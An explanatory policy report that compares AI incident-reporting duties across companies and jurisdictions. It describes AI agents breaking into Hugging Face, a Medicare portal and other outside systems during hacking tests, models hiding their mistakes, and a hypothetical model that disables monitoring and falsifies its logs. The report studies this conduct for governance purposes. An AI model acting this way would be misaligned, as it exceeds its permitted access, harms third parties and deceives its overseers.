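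OpenAI has an internal plan for responding to AI safety incidents. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the plan has a broad scope and its definitions are "optimized for operational decision-making", but the framework doesn't include those definitions. After identifying an incident, staff analyse whether any law requires a report and whether other outreach is advisable. The framework therefore doesn't require OpenAI to notify anyone of an incident unless the law does.

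OpenAI went further in September 2026, with a voluntary process for disclosing misalignment. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the definition of misalignment as a model's or agent's goals or actions diverging from human intentions and values. This definition doesn't require harm and, read literally, would include a coding agent that deletes a comment its user wanted to keep, so in practice the scope depends on what OpenAI's staff consider worth publishing.

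Any OpenAI employee can flag a case for review by the safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company intends to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer, though OpenAI may issue an initial notice. A break-in at another company would presumably be one of these. If reviewers decide against disclosure, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leadership, but nobody outside OpenAI has a say in the decision.

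OpenAI published six cases with the process, including models that left instructions for hiding their mistakes and agents that passed messages through an internal software repository. The earliest case dates from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI said the reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, so it may have taken several months to notice some of the cases.

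Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards exists. That is a fair claim about misalignment that causes no harm. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that some events, such as OpenAI's agents filling a dormant wiki with posts, don't fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. Reports under the Code go to authorities, whereas OpenAI's new reports go to the public.

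Anthropic's policy relies on periodic Risk Reports, which the company publishes with some redactions. They assess the overall risk from its models at the time of publication, rather than giving prompt notice of a single event. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework included an aim to inform governments if a model had reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A harmful event was neither required nor sufficient to meet this condition.

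### Voluntary commitments to governments

All five companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments define "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The definition has no compute threshold, so a dangerous model can fall outside it once more capable models appear.

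The commitments don't define "severe risks". Each company promised to set its own thresholds at which such risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below them. A threshold can refer to capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. This freedom made the commitments easy to sign, and is one reason the companies' definitions are hard to compare. The commitments also don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

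In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The news site The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models that reach a company's own thresholds, or some other group.

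### When does a company's definition become binding?

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR's summary of the law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed public accountability for framework commitments, backed by monetary penalties, among the bill's requirements.

A company with several safety documents can choose which one the law enforces. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is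 unacceptable, but it does not expressly promise to halt development.

If OpenAI kept training a Critical model without specifying the safeguards, it would break the *Preparedness Framework*, but California might struggle to show that OpenAI had violated the separate document that SB 53 enforces. A court could still read the two documents together, because OpenAI describes them as together setting out its practices. If OpenAI falsely announced that it had halted training, it could also break SB 53's rule against misleading statements, even if continuing the training was not a violation.

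The two documents also cover different models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal compute thresholds, unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, and applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, so a dangerous model that OpenAI is still testing could fall under the *Preparedness Framework* alone.

Anthropic similarly calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirement. Separating them makes sense because a company that wants to promise more than the law requires may hold back if it could be fined for breaking the extra promises. But the separation may also make the best-known safety commitments the hardest to enforce.

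Illinois will add independent audits in 2028, but a company with weak thresholds could pass them easily because, as METR notes, the auditors will check whether a developer followed the required procedures and its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

### What happens when a company rewrites its terms?

Companies often revise these documents. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes were clarifications, such as version 3.1's explanation that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities and not to the productivity of researchers. Others changed the company's commitments. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic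 plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

OpenAI has made comparable changes. Fortune reported that until April 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release any model above "medium risk". The revised framework allowed the release of "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026 because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

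SB 53 allows a large developer to materially modify its framework, but the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's legal document contains a matching commitment. Suppose a framework rules out releasing any model that gives novices "meaningful" help with a biological weapon, and tests suggest that a new model does. The company could change "meaningful" to "decisive", release the model the next day, and publish the change and its reasons up to four weeks later. The release would comply with the new text. The attorney general could dispute the justification or look for a misleading statement, but SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to reject the new definition.

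The penalty may also discourage companies from making precise promises, since vague ones are harder to break. In its legal document, OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts, which commits it to very little. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmaps as public goals and "not hard commitments". Both companies may have good reasons for wanting flexibility, but a court could do little to enforce either statement.

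### Who should write the definitions?

The best argument for company-written definitions is that developers know things legislators don't. Deciding whether a model can attack hardened systems without human help takes specialists, access to the model and expensive tests. Companies can also change their definitions quickly. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, three months after introducing that version of the policy, while California's agency makes recommendations once a year and then has to wait for the Legislature to act.

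Thresholds that a company writes for itself can also burden it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on Astra after finding that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin reports that the company put its largest training run on hold and made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computing they need. No American law required this. OpenAI acted only after the Hugging Face break-in, though, and it had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, despite its expertise, it had underestimated what the model could do.

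The main argument against letting companies judge their own models is self-interest, because the company that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold also loses revenue if it has. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject, with oversight from a board committee. The provisions about competitors are also a concern, because they make what a company considers acceptable risk depend partly on what its rivals do.

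The definitions are also hard to compare. If five companies each announced that no model had crossed a critical threshold, they would be making five different claims, and a regulator couldn't rank them. Shared numerical thresholds for harm would help, and legislators can set those without special knowledge of AI. Capability tests are better left to people who can run them, provided someone outside the company can check the results.

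SB 53 already divides the work roughly this way. The statute sets the numbers that define catastrophic risk, and each developer writes its own capability thresholds, with no minimum standard to meet. An earlier draft defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly analysis. The state therefore has no capability definition of its own for judging the ones companies write.

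## What do China, South Korea and other countries require?

Outside the EU and the three US states, few countries require AI developers to report incidents. China requires cybersecurity incidents to be reported within hours, whether or not AI is involved. South Korea's law on powerful AI models doesn't require developers to report incidents. Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia rely mostly on guidance, though Australia plans to legislate in 2027. Developers working across borders therefore face differing definitions of a reportable event, and many countries have no definition.

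### China's cybersecurity route

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its incident-reporting measures in September 2025, and they took effect on November 1. China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information already imposed the main reporting duties, according to *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown. The measures add severity grades, deadlines and procedures.

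China's cybersecurity incident reporting rules apply to "network operators", which include anyone who owns or manages a network in China or provides services through one. Chinese law defines a network so broadly that network operators can be companies in almost any industry, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's guide, *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. A company that offers a chatbot in China would presumably qualify.

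A cybersecurity incident is an event that harms networks or information systems, or the data or applications in them, and adversely affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error, a software defect or a natural disaster, so an AI system's mistake can count even if nobody attacked anything. The harm must have happened, so the definition leaves out near misses.

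The measures use four grades: general, relatively significant, major and especially major. Operators must report everything above the "general" grade. For an ordinary company, Zhong Lun lists four main criteria for the "relatively significant" grade, any of which would normally be enough:

- disruption of essential services, such as water, transport or medical care, that affects more than 100,000 people or over 30 percent of the population of a prefecture-level area
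- a leak or theft of important data that poses a relatively serious threat to national security and social stability
- a leak of more than 1 million citizens' personal information
- direct economic losses of more than CNY 5 million (roughly $700,000)

In China, an outage of critical infrastructure lasting more than ten minutes can be a reportable incident, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Under the EU AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. China's financial threshold is less than a thousandth of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

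In China, operators of critical information infrastructure must report a cybersecurity incident within one hour, central government bodies within two and everyone else within four, compared with 15 days in California, according to China Law Library's English translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. If a Chinese operator doesn't yet know the cause, its first report can give only basic facts about the system, the event and the response. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must send a full analysis of the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what it has learned.

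In an official question-and-answer reproduced in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, the regulator says that prompt reports help the authorities deal with an incident before the harm spreads. This helps explain the short deadlines. A report filed after four hours may help contain an attack, but it is unlikely to explain why an AI agent behaved as it did. The 30-day analysis is more useful for that.

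The measures leave ordinary penalties to other laws. If a late, false or missing report leads to serious harm, both the operator and the individuals responsible face heavier penalties. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none.

### Which AI failures does China's definition miss?

Suppose an AI agent deletes a Chinese retailer's order records and the retailer loses CNY 6 million. The retailer must report the loss within four hours, even though the developer built the faulty agent. The measures also require operators to contractually oblige their security and maintenance providers to tell them about incidents. A developer that also maintains the retailer's system would therefore have to notify the retailer, but the retailer would still have to inform the state.

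If the agent instead breaks into another company's network, that company must report the break-in once the harm reaches the threshold. The measures don't make clear whether the agent's developer must also report it. The developer is probably a network operator too, but the damage is on the other company's network.

China's measures may cover the theft of model weights better than California's law does. Weights are data, and losing them could easily cost a developer more than CNY 5 million, although it is unclear how much of that the authorities would count as a *direct* loss. If they counted more than CNY 5 million, the developer would have to report the theft within hours, whereas California requires no report until somebody is hurt.

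The measures do not cover harm that leaves networks and data intact. For example, no cybersecurity incident has occurred if a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug, or if a model helps someone make a poison or deceives its developer during an internal test.

China's AI-specific rules don't fill this gap. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires service providers to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes. The duty to report to the government depends on what a model produces, so it would cover a banned text but not an agent's escape from a test environment.

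In October 2025 China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. The clause calls for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, describes it as a statement of principle that places no direct duty on most companies. China does not appear to have adopted a general duty to report AI incidents since then.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

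South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It imposes safety duties on systems trained with a very large amount of computation and separate duties on "high-impact" AI. The Act's Enforcement Decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the three US state laws. The hypothetical model described earlier would therefore fall below the Korean threshold too.

Whether an AI system is "high-impact" depends on how people use it. The category covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. A small program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-impact, even though a far larger general chatbot may not be. Despite the similar name, the category is closer to the EU AI Act's "high-risk" systems than to its "high-impact capabilities".

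Operators of systems above the compute threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must have arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents. But neither the Act nor the Decree creates a channel for reporting those incidents, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The regulator may therefore learn that an operator has an incident process without learning about a particular incident.

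South Korea's only reporting provision is in its AI guidelines for the financial sector. Under these guidelines, financial companies should report immediately to their supervisor if an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk has occurred or may occur. This trigger is broader than the EU's definition of a serious incident because it includes incidents that may occur. The guidelines are voluntary, cover only one industry and set no penalty. In summer 2026 the government was consulting on a draft notification for operators above the compute threshold, which Schwab and colleagues think may close part of the gap.

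### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan has no binding rule aimed at general-purpose AI. Its 2025 AI Promotion Act sets out principles and government responsibilities but no penalties for companies. Schwab and colleagues found two Japanese provisions on incident reporting, one for public bodies and one for companies that sell to them, both connected with the government's own use of AI. A developer may therefore have to accept reporting terms to win government contracts, but it has no equivalent duty if it sells only to the public.

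Japanese guidance can have more influence than its legal status suggests. An expert interviewed for the mapping said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Even if this is generally true, guidance won't lead companies to report incidents unless it includes a request to do so.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute either. Of the sixteen British instruments in the mapping, only two are binding, and each covers a single sector. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it has no statutory mandate and can test only models that companies choose to submit. The only British reporting provision that applies to AI providers is in a non-binding evaluation template. A developer whose agent escaped in Britain might still have to report the incident under data protection or cybersecurity law, depending on what the agent damaged or exposed.

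### Australia after the Medicare breach

Before September 2026, Australia had no binding duty for AI developers to report serious incidents. Its National AI Plan left major AI incidents to the government's general crisis arrangements, according to *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources). The government reconsidered after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had entered a Medicare statistics portal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the breach a month after discovering it.

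The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and method of that disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, covering at least "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". It also recommended looking for ways to encourage reports of near misses. One option is to protect companies that disclose them, much as Australia already limits how agencies can use information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks.

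On November 10, 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It is considering six duties for AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents, independent evaluation of models and published safety frameworks. A separate recommendation is for officials to explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

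The recommendations themselves create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, although headlines that day said Australia would "mandate" reporting. If the bill defines "misaligned behaviour" to include any action that a developer didn't intend, companies could have to report thousands of trivial errors. If it covers only serious harm, it could miss an event like the one that prompted it, since Albanese described the effect on personal privacy as minor. According to Bot Mutiny, he did not answer directly when asked whether the Medicare incident would have broken the proposed laws.

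### How many countries require reports?

Schwab and colleagues looked for reporting duties in twenty "middle-power" jurisdictions. They define these as places that host no frontier model developer but still influence how people use frontier models. The sample includes the EU, South Korea, Japan, the UK, Australia, India and Brazil, but not the United States or China. The figures describe the rules as of July 30, 2026, before Australia's review.

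The researchers counted a provision as a reporting duty if it called for notification of an event involving at least one of the harms in the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. They excluded provisions triggered only by near misses or hazards. They then checked each provision for a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. They consider a duty unenforceable in practice if any of these is missing.

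Of the 105 records on incident reporting, 27 were operative provisions and 78 were confirmed absences, where a completed search found no such duty. The sample covers only twenty jurisdictions, so most of the 78 absences presumably refer to individual laws and guidance documents, not to countries. Ten jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany are covered by EU law, and the other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

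Even the figure of 27 overstates how common reporting is, because "operative" provisions include recommendations, and six of them only promise or authorise a reporting system that does not yet exist. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence, two of them in the EU AI Act and one in a Brazilian resolution on the courts. Outside the EU, no AI provider in the sample had a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents.

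The provisions that do exist outside the EU cover very different events:

| Provision | What triggers a report | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: resolution on AI in the courts | An adverse event involving generative AI in the judiciary | 72 hours | Binding, with corrective orders |
| India: guidance from CERT-In, the national cyber-response agency | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted exploitation | 6 hours | Guidance that uses an existing reporting channel |
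| India: 2026 rules for online intermediaries | Material involving an offence that another law already requires people to report | None stated | Binding; an intermediary that fails to act loses its legal protection |
| South Korea: financial-sector AI guidelines | An AI incident that risks becoming systemic | "Immediately" | Voluntary |

Several of these duties use reporting channels that governments built for other purposes. This saves time because the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. But the channels usually keep their original triggers, so an AI failure that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not require a report, however much harm it does. Israel partly avoided this problem by adapting the trigger. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells the businesses it oversees to report suspicions that arise through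 the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

### Different definitions and missing ones

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions, all but Peru, South Africa and Switzerland, define general-purpose AI or a related term such as generative AI. But most of these definitions are in guidance and strategies. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined impose obligations without defining the class of AI they concern. Only the EU and South Korea use a capability threshold such as training compute, while the other fifteen jurisdictions with definitions describe the technology or what it produces.

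Missing definitions affect developers differently from conflicting ones. A company can apply both China's definition of a cybersecurity incident and the EU's definition of a serious incident to the same event, and report it wherever it qualifies. In South Korea, a company can work out whether its system exceeds the compute threshold, but outside finance it has no definition of a reportable AI incident to apply. Switzerland has neither kind of definition. To align their rules, China and the EU could amend their existing definitions, but Switzerland would have to write new ones.

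A second international comparison also found few working systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries (at most seven) had "relatively stable arrangements" for incident reporting and sharing near misses, which were covered by a single indicator. Most countries were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation or accountability.

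The report defines an AI incident much as the OECD does, so the definition excludes near misses even though the indicator covers them. Like the Seoul commitments, it defines frontier AI by capability, with no compute threshold.

The World Internet Conference's November assessment can't be combined with the count from Schwab and colleagues because they used different criteria. Schwab and colleagues excluded near misses and accepted a single non-binding recommendation as a reporting provision. The World Internet Conference included near misses and looked for stable arrangements, which is a harder standard to meet. A country with one voluntary guideline for banks, such as South Korea, has a reporting provision in Schwab and colleagues' mapping but could easily fall short in the November assessment.

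## Would the same event be reportable under every rule?

In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine calls the EU's definition of a serious incident much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident, because it includes environmental damage and infringements of fundamental rights. The comparison is fair, but the EU's definition doesn't cover everything in California's, and the only way to see where they differ is to apply both to the same events.

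Suppose one company built the model in all five events below. It trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, sells it in the EU and the three US states, earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the Code of Practice. The state laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models then both cover the company and its model, so whether each event is reportable depends on what happened.

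- **Chatbot death.** A man with chest pain asks a general chatbot whether he should go to hospital. It tells him to rest, and he dies that night.
- **Stolen weights.** Thieves copy the model's weights. Nobody has used the copy yet.
- **Hiring tool.** A software company builds a hiring tool on the model. The tool rejects 5,000 qualified applicants in four EU countries because of their ethnicity.
- **Fraud.** Criminals set up a fake investment scheme and leave nearly all the conversations with victims to the model, checking the takings each evening. The victims lose $2 billion.
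- **Deception.** While running routine experiments for the company, the model switches off a monitoring tool and writes false log entries to hide this. An engineer finds out the next day, before any harm occurs.

"Open" marks a result that lawyers could reasonably dispute.

| Event | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU: general-purpose models (Article 55 and the Code) | California, New York and Illinois | OECD term |
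|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot death | No: a general chatbot is not a high-risk system | Yes: the advice indirectly led to a death | No: bad advice is neither a loss of control nor a listed route to catastrophe | Serious AI incident: a death |
| Stolen weights | No: no high-risk system and no listed harm | Open: the Code has a deadline for such thefts, but the Act's definition requires harm | No: no death or injury | Open: probably a serious AI hazard |
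| Hiring tool | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply: a large-scale infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes, if the developer learns of its model's role: the same infringement | No: discrimination is neither injury nor property damage | AI incident, probably serious: a breach of rights |
| Fraud | No: fraud is not a listed high-risk use | Open: lost money may not be "harm to property", and the model did what its users wanted | Open: an evening check may or may not be "meaningful human oversight" | Serious AI incident, probably: a very large financial loss |
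| Deception | No: no high-risk system and no listed harm | No: a near miss at most | Open: reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open: an AI hazard if harm could plausibly follow |

None of the five events is reportable under every rule, and none is definitely reportable under any of the state laws. The OECD's terms probably cover all five, but they don't require reporting.

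These results assume that all the rules are in force. In early December 2026 the New York and Illinois laws are still a few weeks away, and the high-risk rules for hiring tools will not apply until December 2, 2027. Tools that are on the EU market before that date will be subject to the high-risk requirements only if they undergo substantial modification afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the software company left its tool unchanged, it might therefore never have to report the discrimination under Article 73. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.)

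### The kind of harm and its scale

If 60 people had followed the same advice and died, the state laws still wouldn't require the company to report it. They would require a report if the model had instead escaped the company's control and injured one person. So the number of deaths doesn't explain why the EU and state rules treat the chatbot case differently. The state laws depend on what the model was doing, while the EU definition depends mainly on what happened to the victim.

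The state laws would not require a report about the hiring tool, however many applicants it rejected, because the harms they cover are death, injury and property damage.

Under EU law, scale matters for the hiring tool in only one of the two columns. The large-scale test in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies only to high-risk systems, so the developer of the underlying model might have to report a single wrongful rejection when the company selling the tool might not. This is odd because both duties use the same definition, and the Commission could remove the difference by explaining that definition the same way for both.

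The two-day deadline for widespread infringements may apply because the applicants live in four EU countries. The European Commission applies that deadline only to events that are already serious incidents, so a cross-border infringement that was not a serious incident would not need a report.

For the fraud, the dollar threshold matters only under the state laws. If the victims had lost $900 million, those laws would no longer cover the fraud, but it would still be an AI incident under the OECD's definition. In the EU, it is unclear whether stolen money counts as harm to property, because the draft's usability test suits physical objects better. But victims can't use stolen money, and under the draft, providers should also consider monetary value and the effect on victims' livelihoods. The loss is therefore more likely than not to count, at least if the AI Office applies the draft's reasoning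 to general-purpose models.

Counting the fraud as one incident or many could determine whether state laws require a report, but under the Code the count mostly affects paperwork. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a signatory add similar serious incidents to its report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. If the chatbot's advice led to three deaths in a week, the developer could cover them in one report.

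### Causation and control

Suppose doctors estimate that the man who died would have had a 30 percent chance of surviving if he had gone straight to hospital. The Commission's draft adds, in brackets, two looser versions of its "but for" test, under which the harm must have been "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to have occurred otherwise. The advice fails the "more probable" version at 30 percent but might meet the "reasonably likely" one. Under the Code, a developer has to report once it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", so waiting for a firmer estimate would be unwise.

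The developer could also argue that the man misused the chatbot, particularly if its terms of service warned against relying on it for medical advice. The draft excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors. But the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". People routinely ask chatbots about their symptoms, so the misuse argument is weak.

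The same definition helps bring the fraud within EU law, since developers know that criminals use their models. The states' definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct that would be theft if a human did it, and AGORA's copy of SB 53 specifically includes "theft by false pretense", meaning theft by lying to the victim. The fraud is therefore the kind of crime covered, and the loss is large enough. The remaining questions are whether the scheme was a single incident and whether the model acted without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

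If a second gang ran an identical scheme but approved every message before the model sent it, the victims and the losses would be the same. The developer would have nothing to report to the state, however, because the human oversight would plainly be meaningful.

Some developers may resist calling their model a cause because they fear accepting blame. New York's law partly addresses this by leaving a large frontier developer free to assert that another person or factor was responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. The developer could therefore report the fraud and still blame the gang.

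In the deception case there is no harm to trace, and the results for the EU and the states are reversed. The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that evades oversight, which describes the false log entries well. But none of the Code's reporting deadlines mentions deception, so the event is at most a near miss.

That answer could change if the model had also gained access to the secure storage that held its own weights. That access would be exfiltration under the Code, and whether the event was reportable would be as open to argument as it was for the theft.

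### Does each law's purpose justify the differences?

These rules have different purposes and were not designed to give the same answers. Article 73 is a product safety rule, and the Commission's draft describes its first aim as an early warning system for harmful patterns in high-risk systems. The state laws are about catastrophes. The findings in California's SB 53 refer to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems and to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The OECD wrote its definitions so that countries could compare events, which calls for broad terms. On this view, it is not a problem that SB 53 leaves out a discriminatory hiring tool, because the law was written to address catastrophes.

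Sidhu and colleagues accept that several ways of classifying incidents can coexist, since each may answer a different question, but they argue that inconsistent legal definitions cause friction and "must ultimately be reconciled" because they determine people's obligations. That seems too strong for the chatbot and the hiring tool. A law about catastrophes would gain little from reports of individual rejections, and it isn't aimed at companies like the one that built the tool. Fine notes that an organisation that connects a frontier model to its own application is not training a new model, so it is very unlikely to fall under SB 53. New York's law also states that its duties add to those under other laws, which suggests that legislators expected other rules to deal with other harms.

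The argument from purpose works only if another rule covers the event, which depends partly on where it happens. If the man with chest pain lived in Ohio, no state frontier law would require a report. Article 73 wouldn't require one either, even if the chatbot were a high-risk system, because providers report to the authorities of the EU country where the incident occurred. Article 55 doesn't specify where the harm must occur, so an American death might be reportable in the EU but nowhere in the United States, though a developer could well dispute that.

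Even where a rule applies, someone has to notice the harm. Each applicant whom the hiring tool rejects sees only one rejection. Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with such diffuse effects, and then rely entirely on reports from the people affected. The developer of the underlying model is even further removed from the applicants than the tool's developer or deployer.

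Stolen weights are the hardest case for the argument from purpose, because a report would serve the aims of both the EU and the states. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. The Code's glossary describes one class of attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Both texts treat theft as a danger that companies should prepare for. Yet if weights are stolen but nobody is hurt, the states require no report, and whether the EU requires one is open to dispute. Herbosch and Bastians point out that legislators didn't adapt the EU's definition of a serious incident when they added the rules on models. The gap looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice about purpose.

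Other laws may fill part of this gap. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality of stored data, among other things, so the theft would count. But companies have to report only significant incidents, and only if they are in listed sectors. The report goes to a cybersecurity authority, which may not know what a thief could do with the model.

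The deception case is a little better covered. California requires large developers to plan for the risk that a model used internally will get around its oversight, so the engineer's discovery might appear in one of the company's regular risk summaries to the state. But those summaries cover general risks, so the company need not mention the specific incident in which the model falsified its logs.

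The argument from purpose is stronger for the fraud. Police and banks already investigate large frauds, and a law aimed at autonomous models can reasonably leave crimes directed by humans to them. But they cannot see how the gang used the model or whether other customers are using it the same way. The developer can often see both, yet the state laws would not require it to tell anyone if the gang approved every message.

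## How did the definitions fare when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. According to Fischer and Presta, by the end of November none of these break-ins had clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Commentators still disagree about whether the best-known one, the attack on Hugging Face, was a serious incident under EU law.

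### What the agents reached

The attack on Hugging Face is the most severe case in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company's running account of its review. OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to other people's Hugging Face accounts on July 10. Over the next few days, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and collected a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. An internal OpenAI research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, copied some private evaluation data into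 a public dataset.

Hugging Face alerted the authorities, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services.

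An OpenAI model had already entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. It accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

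OpenAI discovered the Medicare access while reviewing older activity after the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian and TechCrunch reporting, describes what followed. On September 10, 84 days after the access, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff read the email the next day, but the agency did not notify the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, until September 15. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

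In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested models from two developers on simulated networks and deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute found 19 events that went beyond the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with outside companies and used an access token that another developer's agent had exposed.

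Sol also exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system queried the server. The other 17 events involved another developer's models.

In another case, an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three organisations during the summer, according to Constantin. On September 18, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it took to be part of a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). An outside lab was running the test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

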